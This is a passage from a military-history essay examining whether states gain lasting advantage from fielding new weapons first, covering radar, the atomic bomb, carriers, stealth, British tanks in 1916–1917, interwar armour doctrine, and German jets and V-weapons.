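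General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the monopoly to last at least twenty years. Civilian scientists at Los Alamos, where his project designed the bomb, said in September 1945 that other countries could probably build one within a few years, and they were right. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, helped Soviet scientists learn about plutonium early in 1943. Brow thinks the Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without him, but later.

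Historians and strategists dispute what the United States gained from having the atomic bomb first, although that lead should have been decisive if any was. On the favourable view, which Brow shares, the bomb offset the much larger Soviet army and let the United States send its soldiers home. On this view, it also gave President Truman the confidence to keep the country committed to Europe and to resist when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

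But the Soviet Union began that blockade and tightened its control of eastern Europe before it had a bomb. American officials had already concluded that a temporary monopoly gave them little leverage, and they rejected proposals to prolong it by attacking countries that tried to build their own bombs. They also had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Nobody can know what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb. The monopoly probably helped to deter him from going further, but there is little evidence that it forced him to give up anything he already held.

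Brow dates the end of the American advantage to the first Soviet test, in August 1949. That is arguably too early, because one test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal or a reliable way to reach American cities. Even in 1960 it had 354 strategic warheads to the Americans' 3,127. Brow also puts the American lead in hydrogen bombs at only nine months, from November 1952 to August 1953. But the 1953 Soviet device used a more limited design, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans.

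### Carriers and the limits of owning the first one

Britain put HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, into service in September 1918. Britain lost its lead mainly for organisational reasons. The Royal Navy still gave priority to battleships, and the RAF controlled most of the carriers' aircraft between the wars, so few officers could reach the top of the navy through a career in aviation. The US Navy, by contrast, kept its own air arm and reserved command of its carriers for aviators.

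The first American carrier, *Langley*, was a slow converted coal ship, and its crew used it to work out how to launch and recover many aircraft quickly. In an exercise in January 1929, the much faster *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock attack on the Panama Canal. *Langley* gives some support to the case for early fielding, because the navy learned a great deal from a poor ship, though it did so in peacetime, when a failed experiment seldom meant losing more than an aircraft or two.

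Japan was the first to use aircraft carriers together on a large scale, and sent six of them against Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Six months later it lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway, and American shipyards then built far more than Japan could.

### Why stealth lasted longer than radar

Brow compared radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four variables. The first is political context, including who the rivals are and what each fears. The second is a country's scientific and industrial base. The third is security, which means keeping the technology secret. The fourth is systemic integration, which means fitting the technology into a strategy and a way of fighting.

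He ranked integration and an unstable political context highest. A strong industrial base matters too, but he treated it as a minimum requirement, since a state without one can't compete at all. He thought secrecy adds only a little time, because rivals start looking for an answer once they see a weapon work.

The United States integrated stealth well by pairing aircraft that were hard to detect on radar with precision-guided bombs. This let it strike deep inside Iraq in 1991 without first destroying the air defences. The F-117 stealth fighter flew about 2 per cent of the attack sorties in that war and hit nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets.

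However, a large part of the twenty-year figure reflects the absence of a strong rival. American engineers designed stealth to get past Soviet defences, but the United States never used it against them. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and for the next decade American stealth aircraft flew against much weaker countries. The end date is also approximate. Brow chose 2002 because Chinese and Russian countermeasures were emerging by then and an American think tank published its first public papers on them that year. He concludes that the United States should not expect such long leads against capable rivals.

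Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four variables. Stealth differed from radar in its secrecy, its cost and the weakness of the enemies it was used against, and any of these might explain why its lead lasted longer.

### The firsts that nobody celebrates

Brow's cases, like most lists of this kind, including the one in the table, also favor successes. Historians write about Chain Home because Britain won the battle, and they write less about weapons that a state fielded first to little effect. A sample of famous innovations therefore makes fielding first look better than it is.

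France gained no lasting advantage from two weapons it fielded early. In 1860 it commissioned *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. Britain responded within about a year with *Warrior*, a larger and faster ship, and then outbuilt the French. In the same decade France secretly developed the mitrailleuse, an early rapid-fire gun, and had it in service when war with Prussia began in 1870. The army had kept the gun so secret that few soldiers had trained with it. In battle the army often used it like artillery, at ranges where Prussian cannon could destroy it.

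A fair test would take every case in which one state fielded a technology first, regardless of outcome, and count how many of those states gained a lasting advantage. None of the studies above does this. The famous cases can show that fielding first sometimes brings an advantage, but not how often.

### What the successes shared

The successful states had a definite job for the new technology and people who had practised it before the decisive moment. Fighter Command had rehearsed interceptions for four years, and American carrier crews had nearly two decades of exercises behind them. Even the bomber unit that attacked Hiroshima had trained for months with dummy bombs. Most of the successful states could also build in quantity, which mattered more as rivals caught up.

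The features that successful cases share may not have caused their success, since failed cases may share them too. Radar is the best case for checking this, because in 1940 Germany had stronger industry and better radar sets than Britain but lacked a filter room to combine reports from its stations.

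## Did Britain waste the tank by using it in 1916?

Britain practised with its radar for almost four years before relying on it, but it sent its first tanks into battle about three months after crews began training on them. They attacked on 15 September 1916, during the Somme offensive in France, and helped capture two villages. The British commander, General Sir Douglas Haig, had hoped to break through the German lines. The events of the next two years do not support his critics, who have accused him ever since the attack of wasting a secret weapon. Britain later fell behind Germany in tank warfare, for reasons that had little to do with the decision to use tanks in 1916.

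### The first attack

The tank's designers wanted a machine that could crush barbed wire, cross trenches and destroy machine-gun posts ahead of the infantry. The first model, the Mark I, weighed about 28 tons and went no faster than four miles an hour. Ventham (2016), in *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training*, describes novice crews with too few vehicles to train on, and tactics devised with no combat experience to draw on.

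According to the usual figures, given in the Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, the army assigned 49 tanks to the attack, 32 reached the start line and 18 went into action, while the others broke down or got stuck. Scientific American's *New Technology for 1916* says that perhaps 27 reached the German front lines. The counts may differ partly because a tank could get that far without achieving anything. Jankowski's *The first tanks and the Battle of Somme* counts 18 tanks that took part effectively.

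Many of the crews had never seen a battlefield. William Dawson, a tank gunner, recalled inadequate briefings and "little or no co-operation between the infantry and the tanks". Most of Haig's immediate subordinates had learned only the month before that tanks existed.

The attack also shows how an unreliable weapon can weaken a reliable one. British infantry normally advanced behind a creeping barrage, a curtain of shellfire that moved ahead of them. The slow tanks had to start before the infantry, so the gunners left lanes in the barrage for them. History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* notes that planners had sent the tanks against the main German strong points, so in some places the lanes left those positions free of shellfire. If a tank broke down there, the infantry had to attack the strong point without the support of either the tank or the barrage.

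The army sent three tanks against the Quadrilateral, a fortified position on the right of the attack, but two broke down before they reached their assembly point. Headquarters approved a request to close the lane left for the tanks in the barrage, but the gunners did not carry out the order. The third tank fired on British troops by mistake until an officer ran up and redirected its crew. The infantry then met uncut wire and massed machine-gun fire, and the position held out for three more days. The tanks were only part of the trouble, because the earlier bombardment had also missed the Quadrilateral.

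Things went better at Flers, where one tank drove up the main street with infantry behind it. Overall, the British advanced about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front. That was far better than on 1 July, the disastrous first day of the offensive, but the army also had about twice as many guns per yard of front. Jankowski thinks the tanks hardly affected the outcome.

### The case against Haig and the case for him

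Colonel Ernest Swinton, an army engineer, had proposed a machine like the tank in 1914. The Institution of Royal Engineers credits him with working out how to use it and training the first crews. He insisted that the army should not waste tanks by using them in small numbers. *Notes on Tactics for Tanks*, dated 11 June 1916 and available from the Western Front Association, likewise advised against using them in "driblets", because a concentrated attack would make full use of surprise. The notes envisaged a 12-mile front with a tank every 150 to 200 yards, which would have taken 105 to 140 tanks, at least twice as many as Haig had.

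Winston Churchill, who had sponsored early work on tanks as head of the Admiralty, wanted to wait longer still. Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development* quotes the journalist Charles Repington as saying that Churchill hoped to build about a thousand tanks and then win a great battle with them by surprise. *Tanks in World War I* quotes Churchill's later complaint that his "land battleships" had been "let off prematurely and on a petty scale".

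Haig's defenders reply that he expected to win that September. He believed the German army was close to collapse and the autumn rains would soon stop the offensive. An article in The Spectator (1956) argues that, given this belief, headquarters could hardly have held back any weapon it had. History of War adds that the case for waiting assumed the attack would fail. But Haig was wrong about the German army, and not everyone in command shared his confidence in the tank. Sir William Robertson, the head of the army in London, called tanks a "somewhat desperate innovation" in a letter quoted by Cooper in *Haig's War Diaries*.

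The defenders also argue that using tanks early helped the army learn how to fight with them. Nobody yet knew how to coordinate tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft under fire, and Jankowski thinks learning to do so took experience more than imagination. One British officer called the attack "a very valuable try-out".

### Did the British lose the advantage of surprise?

If the critics were right, the Germans would have used the warning to build their own tanks or make British tanks useless. They built few tanks and only partly countered the British ones.

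Jankowski writes that the failure on the Somme convinced the German high command that tanks had no future. Senior staff officers claimed, wrongly, that their infantry laughed at the tanks. Jankowski's account is a little too simple, because 1914-1918-online records that Germany set up a tank department in September 1916. But the A7V, the only German-designed tank to see combat, did not reach the battlefield until early 1918, and Germany completed only about twenty for fighting. When the war ended, Germany had 45 front-line tanks, at least 25 of which must have been captured, against the Allies' 3,500.

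Some of Haig's defenders credit the early attack with lulling the Germans into this neglect. It may have helped, but Germany had other reasons not to build many tanks. War History Online's *A7V* suggests that an army mostly on the defensive had less use for an offensive weapon, and says that the Germans prioritized anti-tank weapons and tactics. The A7V was also complicated and expensive. Germany might have been just as slow to build tanks if the British had waited, and Haig could not have counted on his enemy drawing the wrong conclusion.

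The better test of surprise came at Cambrai, in northern France, on 20 November 1917. Britain had assembled 476 tanks, including 378 for combat. They crossed barbed wire that the Germans had thought impregnable, and the attackers advanced up to five miles in a day. The Germans had known about tanks for fourteen months by then. They expected an attack on one part of the front and thought it might include tanks, but did not foresee its scale.

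Much of the surprise at Cambrai came from the artillery. Gunners normally fired ranging shots for days before an attack, so the enemy knew one was coming. This time they calculated their aim in advance and opened fire with about a thousand guns as the attack began. The tanks made this possible because they could flatten the wire, which had previously taken a long bombardment. An army can therefore surprise its enemy with a familiar weapon by hiding when, where and in what numbers it will be used.

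The Germans had made some use of the fourteen months between the tank's debut and Cambrai. At the village of Flesquières, gunners who included a specialist anti-tank unit knocked out almost forty tanks. But this unit had learned from fighting French tanks, which first went into battle on 16 April 1917, when France lost 76 of its 132, according to 1914-1918-online. By holding its own tanks back, Britain could therefore have kept the secret for only about seven more months, unless it had persuaded France to wait too. It would also have had far fewer than Churchill's thousand tanks by then, since even at Cambrai that November it had fewer than five hundred.

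Cambrai gave Britain no lasting gain of ground. On the first day 179 tanks dropped out, 71 through mechanical failure, 65 through enemy action and most of the rest because they got stuck. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and recovered most of the ground they had lost. But they now took massed tanks seriously and spent scarce resources on defences against them. Cambrai has a better claim than Flers to be what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, because most of the tanks at Flers failed and the attack there had not made the weapon's potential clear.

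### Did the British need a battle to learn?

The British did learn some things from the Somme. According to Jankowski's account of the Mark I, later models dropped its steering tail (a pair of wheels at the back) and its wire shield against grenades. Haig also wanted many more tanks after the battle. He told their supporters that the infantry had taken its objectives wherever tanks advanced and had failed where they did not. This overstated the tanks' success, but the commander-in-chief's enthusiasm mattered a good deal because tanks needed factories, steel and men. A successful trial in England might not have impressed him as much.

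The army could have learned other lessons without a battle. Seventeen of the 49 tanks never reached the start line, and long practice drives over broken ground would have exposed many of the same faults. The army could also have rehearsed tanks and infantry together. In February 1916 Swinton had written a paper on how to use tanks, so commanders already had advice.

Commanders also did not always act on experience. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer with the tank force, writes in *Tanks in the Great War 1914-1918* that the Mark I could cross dry, shelled ground slowly but was likely to get stuck after rain had soaked it. In the summer of 1917 Haig sent tanks into the mud of the Third Battle of Ypres, where they again did badly. Cambrai went better partly because Fuller and other tank officers had looked for firm ground, and partly because British artillery and infantry tactics had improved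 since 1916, with or without tanks.

Haig's decision therefore looks defensible, because it gave up little of Britain's lead over Germany and won the tank a powerful supporter. Haig did not think he had time to wait, but if the army had rehearsed for a few more weeks, it would probably have learned more from the first attack and put fewer infantrymen at risk.

### How Britain fell behind

The Allies had an enormous lead in tanks in 1918, and the peace treaty then banned Germany from having any. Any harm Haig did by revealing the tank in 1916 could hardly have mattered by 1940, because every major army had seen tanks in large numbers by the end of the war. British writers such as Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart helped foreign armies more after the war by publishing their ideas about armoured warfare.

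Britain saw little need for a large army after its victory, so it limited military spending. Aberystwyth University's *From Matildas to MBTs* describes the *Independent*, a promising heavy tank that the Tank Corps ordered in 1926. Britain built only one because of the cost. The army kept experimenting, and in 1927 it created the Experimental Mechanised Force, which exercised tanks alongside infantry and other arms, but the difficulty was in what the army built afterwards.

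By the late 1930s the British had split their tanks between army tank brigades, which used slow, heavily armoured tanks to support infantry, and armoured brigades, which used faster "cruiser" tanks for wide turning movements. The cruisers belonged to mobile divisions, which HistoryNet describes as having only a small force of infantry, field artillery and anti-tank guns. The army called this force the "pivot group" because it was meant to support the tanks' manoeuvres. In March 1939 the government ordered four mobile divisions and five army tank brigades, but war began before industry could build most of their tanks.

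German panzer divisions combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, all able to move together. They too began with a high proportion of tanks, which Germany reduced after 1940. A British armoured division in the desert in 1941 typically had six tank regiments and about three infantry battalions. A German one had two or three tank battalions, each about the size of a British tank regiment, and at least four infantry battalions. When British tanks met dug-in anti-tank guns, they had little infantry or artillery to use against them.

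Germany won in May 1940 without having more or better tanks than its opponents. It attacked with about 2,400, while France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had about 4,200, most of them French. Nearly 1,500 of the German tanks were light models armed with machine guns or a small 20-millimetre cannon. The standard German anti-tank gun could seldom pierce the armour of the heaviest French and British tanks.

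But German tanks were easier to fight in and command. Many French turrets held only one man, who had to direct the tank and load and fire its gun. The better German tanks had three men in the turret. A critical essay on the 1940 campaign in the Quarterly Review stresses that Heinz Guderian, the general who did most to develop Germany's tank forces, had ordered radios for its tanks, while the French had too few. A commander with a radio could redirect a whole unit during a battle. Germany had also tested its divisions in Poland the previous autumn and used the winter to retrain and reorganise.

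Britain attacked near Arras on 21 May 1940 with 74 infantry-support tanks, and German anti-tank shells bounced off the thick armour of many of them. But the tanks got ahead of their infantry, and the Germans stopped them with field artillery and 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns.

The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser disputes the view that Germany had found the correct theory of tank warfare and Britain had missed it. He argues that the 1940 campaign did not follow a finished doctrine of Blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". Guderian broke out of his bridgehead at Sedan on his own initiative, against the instructions of Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, which made the attack faster than its planners had expected. The Quarterly Review's critic, who is often polemical, answers that this was not luck, because the German army trained its officers to seize such chances. He adds that Guderian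 had called for fast, concentrated tank attacks in a 1937 book.

The critic is right that German units were well trained, but this does not show that Germany had a finished doctrine. Its generals were still arguing about how to use tanks, which is why Halder tried to restrain Guderian. According to *Desert Armour*, a New York Journal of Books review of a history of the desert war, Germany went furthest in combining arms but still struggled with engines and drive trains, and neither it nor Britain nor Italy had a fully developed tank force when war began.

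### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, thinks the British army was in some ways too radical, whereas the usual explanation for Britain's decline is that conservative generals neglected the tank. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, sets out a theory of when innovation makes a force worse, which he developed further in a 2022 article in *International Security*. The Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) reports that he was still completing a book on the subject.

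Kuo begins with a military service whose commitments are growing while its resources shrink. Its senior officers cannot do everything the government asks with their existing methods, so they gamble on a radically new capability and pay for it by cutting older ones. In war, the service finds that the new capability cannot do the job without the ones it cut, and its combat units have to recover the older methods while fighting. The British made a similar trade for a single morning at Flers, when they gave up parts of their barrage to make room for tanks.

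Kuo compared how British and German tank forces developed between 1919 and 1939 and how they fought in North Africa from 1940 to 1942. Tuck (2023), summarising the British half, describes an army with a forward-looking doctrine of manoeuvre, an experimental force and innovative exercises. But its ideas suited the war badly because they relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry and artillery to cover one another's weaknesses. Germany's army budget, by contrast, grew rapidly from 1933, which on Kuo's theory should have made it easier to add tanks without giving up infantry and artillery.

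The desert war fits the theory in several ways. British tanks repeatedly attacked without enough infantry or artillery, and German anti-tank guns destroyed them in large numbers. In 1942 the British reorganised their armoured divisions, replacing one of each division's two tank brigades with infantry. Osprey Publishing's *Desert Armour Volume 2* finds that the Allies had a much firmer grasp of combined arms in their final offensives in Tunisia in 1943. Kuo would expect this recovery of older methods, although armies that started with better ideas also learn during wars.

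The comparison is weaker evidence that a gamble on tanks caused the early defeats. A shortage of money can produce unreliable tanks, poor training and too few guns without any radical theory. Kuo would say that the shortage encouraged the gamble, but that link makes the two causes hard to separate. The opponent also mattered. In the winter of 1940–41 a small British force, with a tank-heavy armoured division and Indian and Australian infantry, destroyed a much larger Italian army in Libya. The armoured division had the same faults as it had against the Germans a few months later, but the Italians were less able to exploit them. British armour did not always fail against the Germans either. In November 1941 the 4th Armoured Brigade checked a German armoured counter-attack in its first clash with German tanks.

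Kuo also examined how the US Navy and Air Force prepared for strategic bombing before the Korean War, and how the US Army reorganised its divisions in the 1950s and early 1960s. With so few cases, he can show how innovation might harm a force, but not how often it does. His theory implies that, before rushing a new system into service, governments should check what they are cutting to pay for it and whether troops could still fight if it failed.

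## What did Germany gain from early jets and rockets?

In 1944 Germany put the world's first operational jet fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile into service. It surrendered the following May. The Allies fielded no comparable missiles during the war and had no defence against the ballistic missile once it was in flight. Germany therefore had a lead, at least in missiles, but building these weapons used labour, explosives and engineers that it badly needed elsewhere.

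### The engine of the Me 262

According to Bradsher's *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944*, the Messerschmitt 262 was about 100 miles an hour faster than the American P-51 Mustang. It had two Junkers Jumo 004 turbojets. A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The turbine blades spin very fast in very hot gas, and steel that can withstand this needs metals such as nickel and chromium.

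The Allied blockade had left Germany short of alloys for its jet engines. *Goering's Big Bungle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that submarines had first claim on these alloys, so the production engine contained only about a third of the high-grade steel it needed. According to the aviation historian Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the turbine blades slowly stretched (creep), and mechanics had to change the engine once the stretching passed a set limit. The tubes in which the fuel burned were made of mild steel with a baked-on aluminium coating, and they buckled.

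Early Junkers jet engines rarely ran for more than ten hours. By June 1944 the company had raised their nominal life to 25. Sharp (2022), in *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262*, thinks ten hours was the worst case between overhauls and that an engine usually lasted 25 to 30 hours in all. He adds that the short engine life hardly mattered, because few of the aircraft survived that long and pilots wrecked most of them by mistake. Britain's Welland jet engine could run for 150 hours between overhauls, according to Russell's review of Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*.

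The engine also responded slowly to the throttle, and rough handling could put out the flame or start a fire. A pilot who had slowed to land could not safely abort the landing, because the aircraft might hit the ground before the engines regained enough power to climb. Allied fighter pilots soon noticed this and patrolled over the jets' airfields. On 7 October 1944 the first Me 262 fighter unit sent up five aircraft, its most so far. An American pilot, Urban Drew, dived on two of them just after they took off and shot both down. The unit lost a third jet that day and destroyed three American bombers.

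### From the factory to the front

Germany built about 1,400 Me 262s. Price finds that its air force never had more than about 180 with front-line units at once, and never flew more than 58 Me 262 fighter sorties in a day. By January 1945, it had received more than 500, but only about 60 were in operational units, and none of those were day fighters.

Poor pilot training was part of the trouble. Bad weather and American raids kept interrupting it, and one pilot recalled that his ground instruction lasted a single afternoon. Some of his colleagues had flown only about a hundred hours in total. In its first full month of operations, the original fighter unit claimed 19 Allied aircraft but lost six jets in combat and seven more to accidents or technical failures. Galland, the fighter commander, visited in November, withdrew the unit for more training and concluded that sending the jets into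 combat so early and in such small numbers had been a mistake.

The Me 262's best day came on 31 March 1945, when the jets apparently shot down 14 bombers and two fighters and lost four of their own. Those 16 Allied losses were less than 1 per cent of the Allied aircraft over Germany that day. Ten days later, 55 jets took off against more than two thousand American aircraft, and Germany lost 27 of them that day.

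### Did Hitler delay the jet?

Many accounts blame Hitler, who ordered in May 1944 that the Me 262 should serve as a bomber. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team that examined German factories and records as the war ended, took this view. In *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945), it called the order ill-timed and said that virtually every general and manufacturer it had questioned claimed to have been appalled. These witnesses had an obvious reason to blame Hitler, who was dead. The team itself complained in its *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) that senior Germans spent their interviews blaming others.

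Hitler's order to build the Me 262 as a bomber did change what the factories made. Bradsher counts 87 Me 262s built as bombers in June and July 1944 and none as fighters. But the engine was not ready for mass production until June, and production engines appeared in quantity only in August and September. Price says Hitler relaxed the order in September, so it delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. Price also thinks the order had a sensible purpose. Hitler wanted about fifty fast jets to attack Allied troops as they landed in France, and Price believes they might have made the landing at Omaha Beach fail.

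Sharp disagrees with Price about both the order and the engines. He thinks the order contributed to the delay because it banned fighter operations before anyone had designed a bomb rack for the aircraft, and by his account Hitler kept it in force until November. He does not think the engines held the jet back. He finds that by early 1943 Junkers was asking for more airframes to test its engines in, and that Germany had enough engines for every airframe until a brief shortage in December 1944. He blames Willy Messerschmitt for the earlier delay. In May 1943 the air force's leaders decided to replace the Bf 109, the company's profitable standard fighter, with the jet, and Messerschmitt persuaded Hitler to overrule them. Price, however, says that more than a hundred finished fighter airframes were waiting for engines in September 1944, which is hard to reconcile with Sharp's account. Sharp may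 well be right that the company wasted much of 1943, but an Me 262 built sooner would still have flown with an engine that needed replacing after about ten hours.

Germany adopted the jet engine partly because it could build jets with the resources it had left, not only to gain a technological lead. Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024) describes the jet engine as an inferior but cheaper substitute for the piston engine. Russell reports that a Jumo 004 took 700 hours of work to make, against 3,000 for a typical piston engine, and that about a third of the German jet engines never entered service because of poor quality. Sharp notes that each Me 262 needed two engines, which reduced the saving.

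Germany's lead over Britain in jets was also short. The RAF's first jet, the Gloster Meteor, entered service in July 1944, the same month as the Me 262. It was slower, but its engines were far more durable.

### The V-1 and V-2

The German air force developed the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a simple jet engine, and the army developed the V-2, a rocket that climbed to the edge of space and fell faster than sound. The "V" stood for *Vergeltung* (vengeance), a reference to the Allied bombing of German cities. Most of the figures below come from *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (Kloeppel, 1997), a study for the US Air Force's staff college.

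| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | June 1944 | September 1944 |
| Number launched | About 22,500 | About 3,200 |
| Average production cost | 5,000 marks | 121,000 marks |
| Warhead | Just under one ton | About one ton |
| Allied defence in flight | Guns, fighters and balloons | None |

The German army had wanted half of its V-2 rockets to land within about half a mile of the target after a flight of 200 miles. In service, the V-2 could reliably hit only an area about nine miles across. In March 1945 the Germans fired eleven at a Rhine bridge that the Americans had captured at Remagen. All of them missed, one by forty miles. The V-2 and the V-1 flying bomb were useful only against something the size of a city, and the Germans aimed most of them at London and at Antwerp, the Belgian port that supplied the Allied armies.

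The V-weapons killed more than 15,000 people, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *German V-Weapons*. Kloeppel, using a report from April 1945, puts the figure at almost 9,000. The V-2 killed about 2,700 people in Britain. The museum estimates that 20,000 forced labourers died producing the two weapons, so on either count more people died making them than in the attacks.

V-1s could cause alarm, but the Allies soon learned to stop them. In July 1944 the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, aimed them by radar and gave them shells with fuses that went off near the target. The defenders shot down 43 per cent of incoming V-1s in the first week after the move and 83 per cent by September, though far fewer were coming by then because Allied troops had overrun the launch sites in France.

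The V-2 comes closer than any other weapon of the war except the atomic bomb to satisfying the fourth premise of the argument for early fielding, because the Allies could neither copy it in time nor stop it in flight. Still, each rocket did so little damage that Germany gained very little from it. In the months-of-advantage account, a long lead is worth almost nothing if the weapon's effectiveness is close to zero.

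### What the rockets cost

Kloeppel, drawing on the US Strategic Bombing Survey, equates the 30,000 V-1s and 6,000 V-2s that Germany built with 24,000 fighters. That figure is a poor measure of what Germany lost, because by late 1944 it could not use the fighters it already had. Its factories delivered 39,807 aircraft of all types that year, but Allied bombing cut the output of aviation fuel from its synthetic oil plants from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Most of the extra fighters would have stayed on the ground. The survey also found that V-weapons took little production directly from the aircraft industry, though they competed with it for labour and materials.

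Other losses are more plausible. The V-weapons used 36,000 tons of explosives when Germany was adding rock salt to its other munitions to stretch the explosives in them. They also occupied some of Germany's best engineers, and the V-1 sites in France had as many heavy anti-aircraft guns around them as the city of Hamburg.

Germany's V-weapons did divert Allied resources. From August 1943 to August 1944 the Allies devoted 14 per cent of their bombing sorties to V-weapon sites and factories, and at first about ten fighter squadrons had to defend London against the V-1. The cheap V-1 was probably a better diversion than the expensive V-2. Neufeld, in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, points out that the Allies diverted fewer resources to stopping the V-2 because they had no defence against it.

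### Too late or too early?

Neufeld, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, argues that Germany's jets and missiles came too early. The jet engines were still unreliable, and the missiles lacked accurate guidance and nuclear warheads. He also argues that Hitler had already doomed Germany in 1941 by bringing first the Soviet Union and then the United States into the war against it. Neufeld once overheard a visitor beside the museum's V-2 say that the Nazis might have won if they had had it sooner. German generals encouraged this belief in their memoirs by blaming Hitler for delaying the new weapons.

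Kloeppel had reached a similar verdict in 1997, concluding that Germany developed and deployed the V-1 and V-2 too early rather than too late. He lists the faults that both missiles still had when they entered service. V-2s tended to break up as they fell towards the target. About a quarter of the V-1s never reached the English coast, and some circled over their own launch sites. The Allied invasion had forced the Germans to use the weapons before fixing these problems.

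A few more months of trials might have stopped V-2s from breaking up, but they would not have produced the computers, guidance and atomic warheads that made missiles valuable decades later. Larger numbers would not have made the V-2 effective either. Churchill calculated that even 120 V-weapons a day, with none shot down, would have equalled two or three one-ton bombs on each square mile every week. All the V-1s and V-2s that Germany launched carried roughly 24,000 tons of explosive, less than 1 per cent of what Allied bombers dropped in the European war.

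The Me 262 was a better weapon, and its failure had more to do with the state of the war. Germany's piston-engined fighters were mature, and its factories built more fighters in September 1944 than in any earlier month, yet they could not stop the bombers either. Better engines or more jets would not have been enough without trained pilots, fuel and airfields safe from attack. The Me 262's immaturity made these problems worse, because a difficult aircraft needs better pilots and Germany was running out of them.

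The Me 262 jet might have mattered if it had arrived a year earlier. On 14 October 1943 the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers they sent to Schweinfurt, a centre of ball-bearing production, and stopped flying so deep into Germany without fighter escort. Jets that autumn could have increased bomber losses further before the long-range Mustang fighters arrived. The US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Me 262s with good pilots, available six months sooner, would have sharply increased Allied losses but might not have changed the course of the war.

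Germany could hardly have got its jets sooner by cutting tests short. It had three Me 262s flying in May 1943 and ordered mass production that August, ten months before the engine was ready for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the delay to February 1940, when Hermann Goering, the head of the air force, halted jet development because he expected to win the war by 1941. Only about 35 engineers stayed on the engine programme. This is evidence for starting research early rather than for fielding a weapon before it works.

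### Was the gamble rational?

A losing side has reason to take risks that would be foolish for a winning side. Suppose that building more ordinary weapons gives a country a 1 per cent chance of avoiding defeat, while an untried weapon gives it 3 per cent but will most likely waste the money. If avoiding defeat is all that counts, the untried weapon is the better choice. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Hitler seems to have reasoned this way. According to a US Department of Defense history, he realised in 1942 that Germany would lose a long war on two fronts and ordered a range of experimental weapons, hoping that one might reverse the war's course.

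The argument works only if the weapon could plausibly change the result. The Me 262 could, because Germany needed to stop the bombers and a fast, heavily armed fighter might have helped. The V-2 was a much worse bet because it could change the result only by breaking British morale, which months of heavier bombing in 1940 and 1941 had failed to do. Desperation also does not explain the V-2's origins, since the German army began working on rockets in the early 1930s. British analysts compared the V-2 with the Heinkel 111, an ageing German bomber, and found that the bomber carried more, hit more accurately and cost less, although it was easier to shoot down. Kloeppel found no evidence that the Germans made such a comparison.

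Hitler's interests in the gamble also differed from those of ordinary Germans. He could not expect to survive defeat, so he had little to lose from a longer war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that ordinary Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to, and the forced labourers had no say either.

Germany's desperation in 1944 might excuse a gamble on immature weapons, but a government that believes it is ahead has a position to protect. By the same reasoning, the Allies should have avoided such a gamble.

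### Who gained from the German weapons

The victors got most of the benefit. Wernher von Braun, the V-2's chief engineer, went to the United States with many of his staff and worked on its military rockets and then on the rockets that took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union copied the V-2 and developed it into later missiles, including the Scud, which Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. Both countries added nuclear warheads, which made missiles useful even when they were inaccurate.

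Germany built more than 6,500 jet engines, nine times as many as Britain, according to Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale*. But the Americans based their first jet engines on a design that Britain shared with them in 1941. The Soviet Union began by copying captured German engines, then bought Rolls-Royce engines from Britain in 1946 and developed them to power the MiG-15, the fighter that American pilots faced over Korea in 1950.

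## Why did the United States, not the Soviet Union, profit from precision strike?

Germany fielded the V-2 but could not aim it at anything smaller than a city. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had nearly the opposite problem, because its general staff understood better than their Western counterparts how accurate weapons would change warfare, but its factories could not make the electronics. The United States had the electronics and built the weapons before working out their full significance.

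The Soviets called the central idea the reconnaissance-strike complex. It combined sensors that watch a wide area, guided weapons, and an automated command network that joins them so that a weapon arrives soon after a sensor finds the target. A guided bomb can destroy a bridge without such a network because the bridge doesn't move, but a tank column may have moved several miles by the time anyone has studied a photograph of it.

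*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) classifies precision strikes as short-range or long-range by whether planners already know the target's location, regardless of how far the weapon flies. By this definition, the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad's telephone exchange in 1991 made a short-range strike because planners already knew the address, while a drone that hits a moving man in Pakistan on orders from Nevada makes a long-range strike.

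### The theory of Marshal Ogarkov

Adamsky (2010), in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, traces the theory to the mid-1970s. Soviet military forecasters had counted two revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, the first brought by engines and aircraft and the second by nuclear missiles. They decided that microelectronics, lasers and computers were starting a third. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff from 1977, adopted the idea, and officers who had written about it moved into key posts. They revived a Soviet theory from the 1930s, "deep operations", which called for attacking an enemy army throughout its depth at once. Guided missiles offered a new way to do that.

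Ogarkov wrote in May 1984 that new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive as existing ones, which would bring them close to nuclear weapons in effect. Other Soviet authors expected a single shot to destroy its target 60 to 90 per cent of the time, even if the target was moving.

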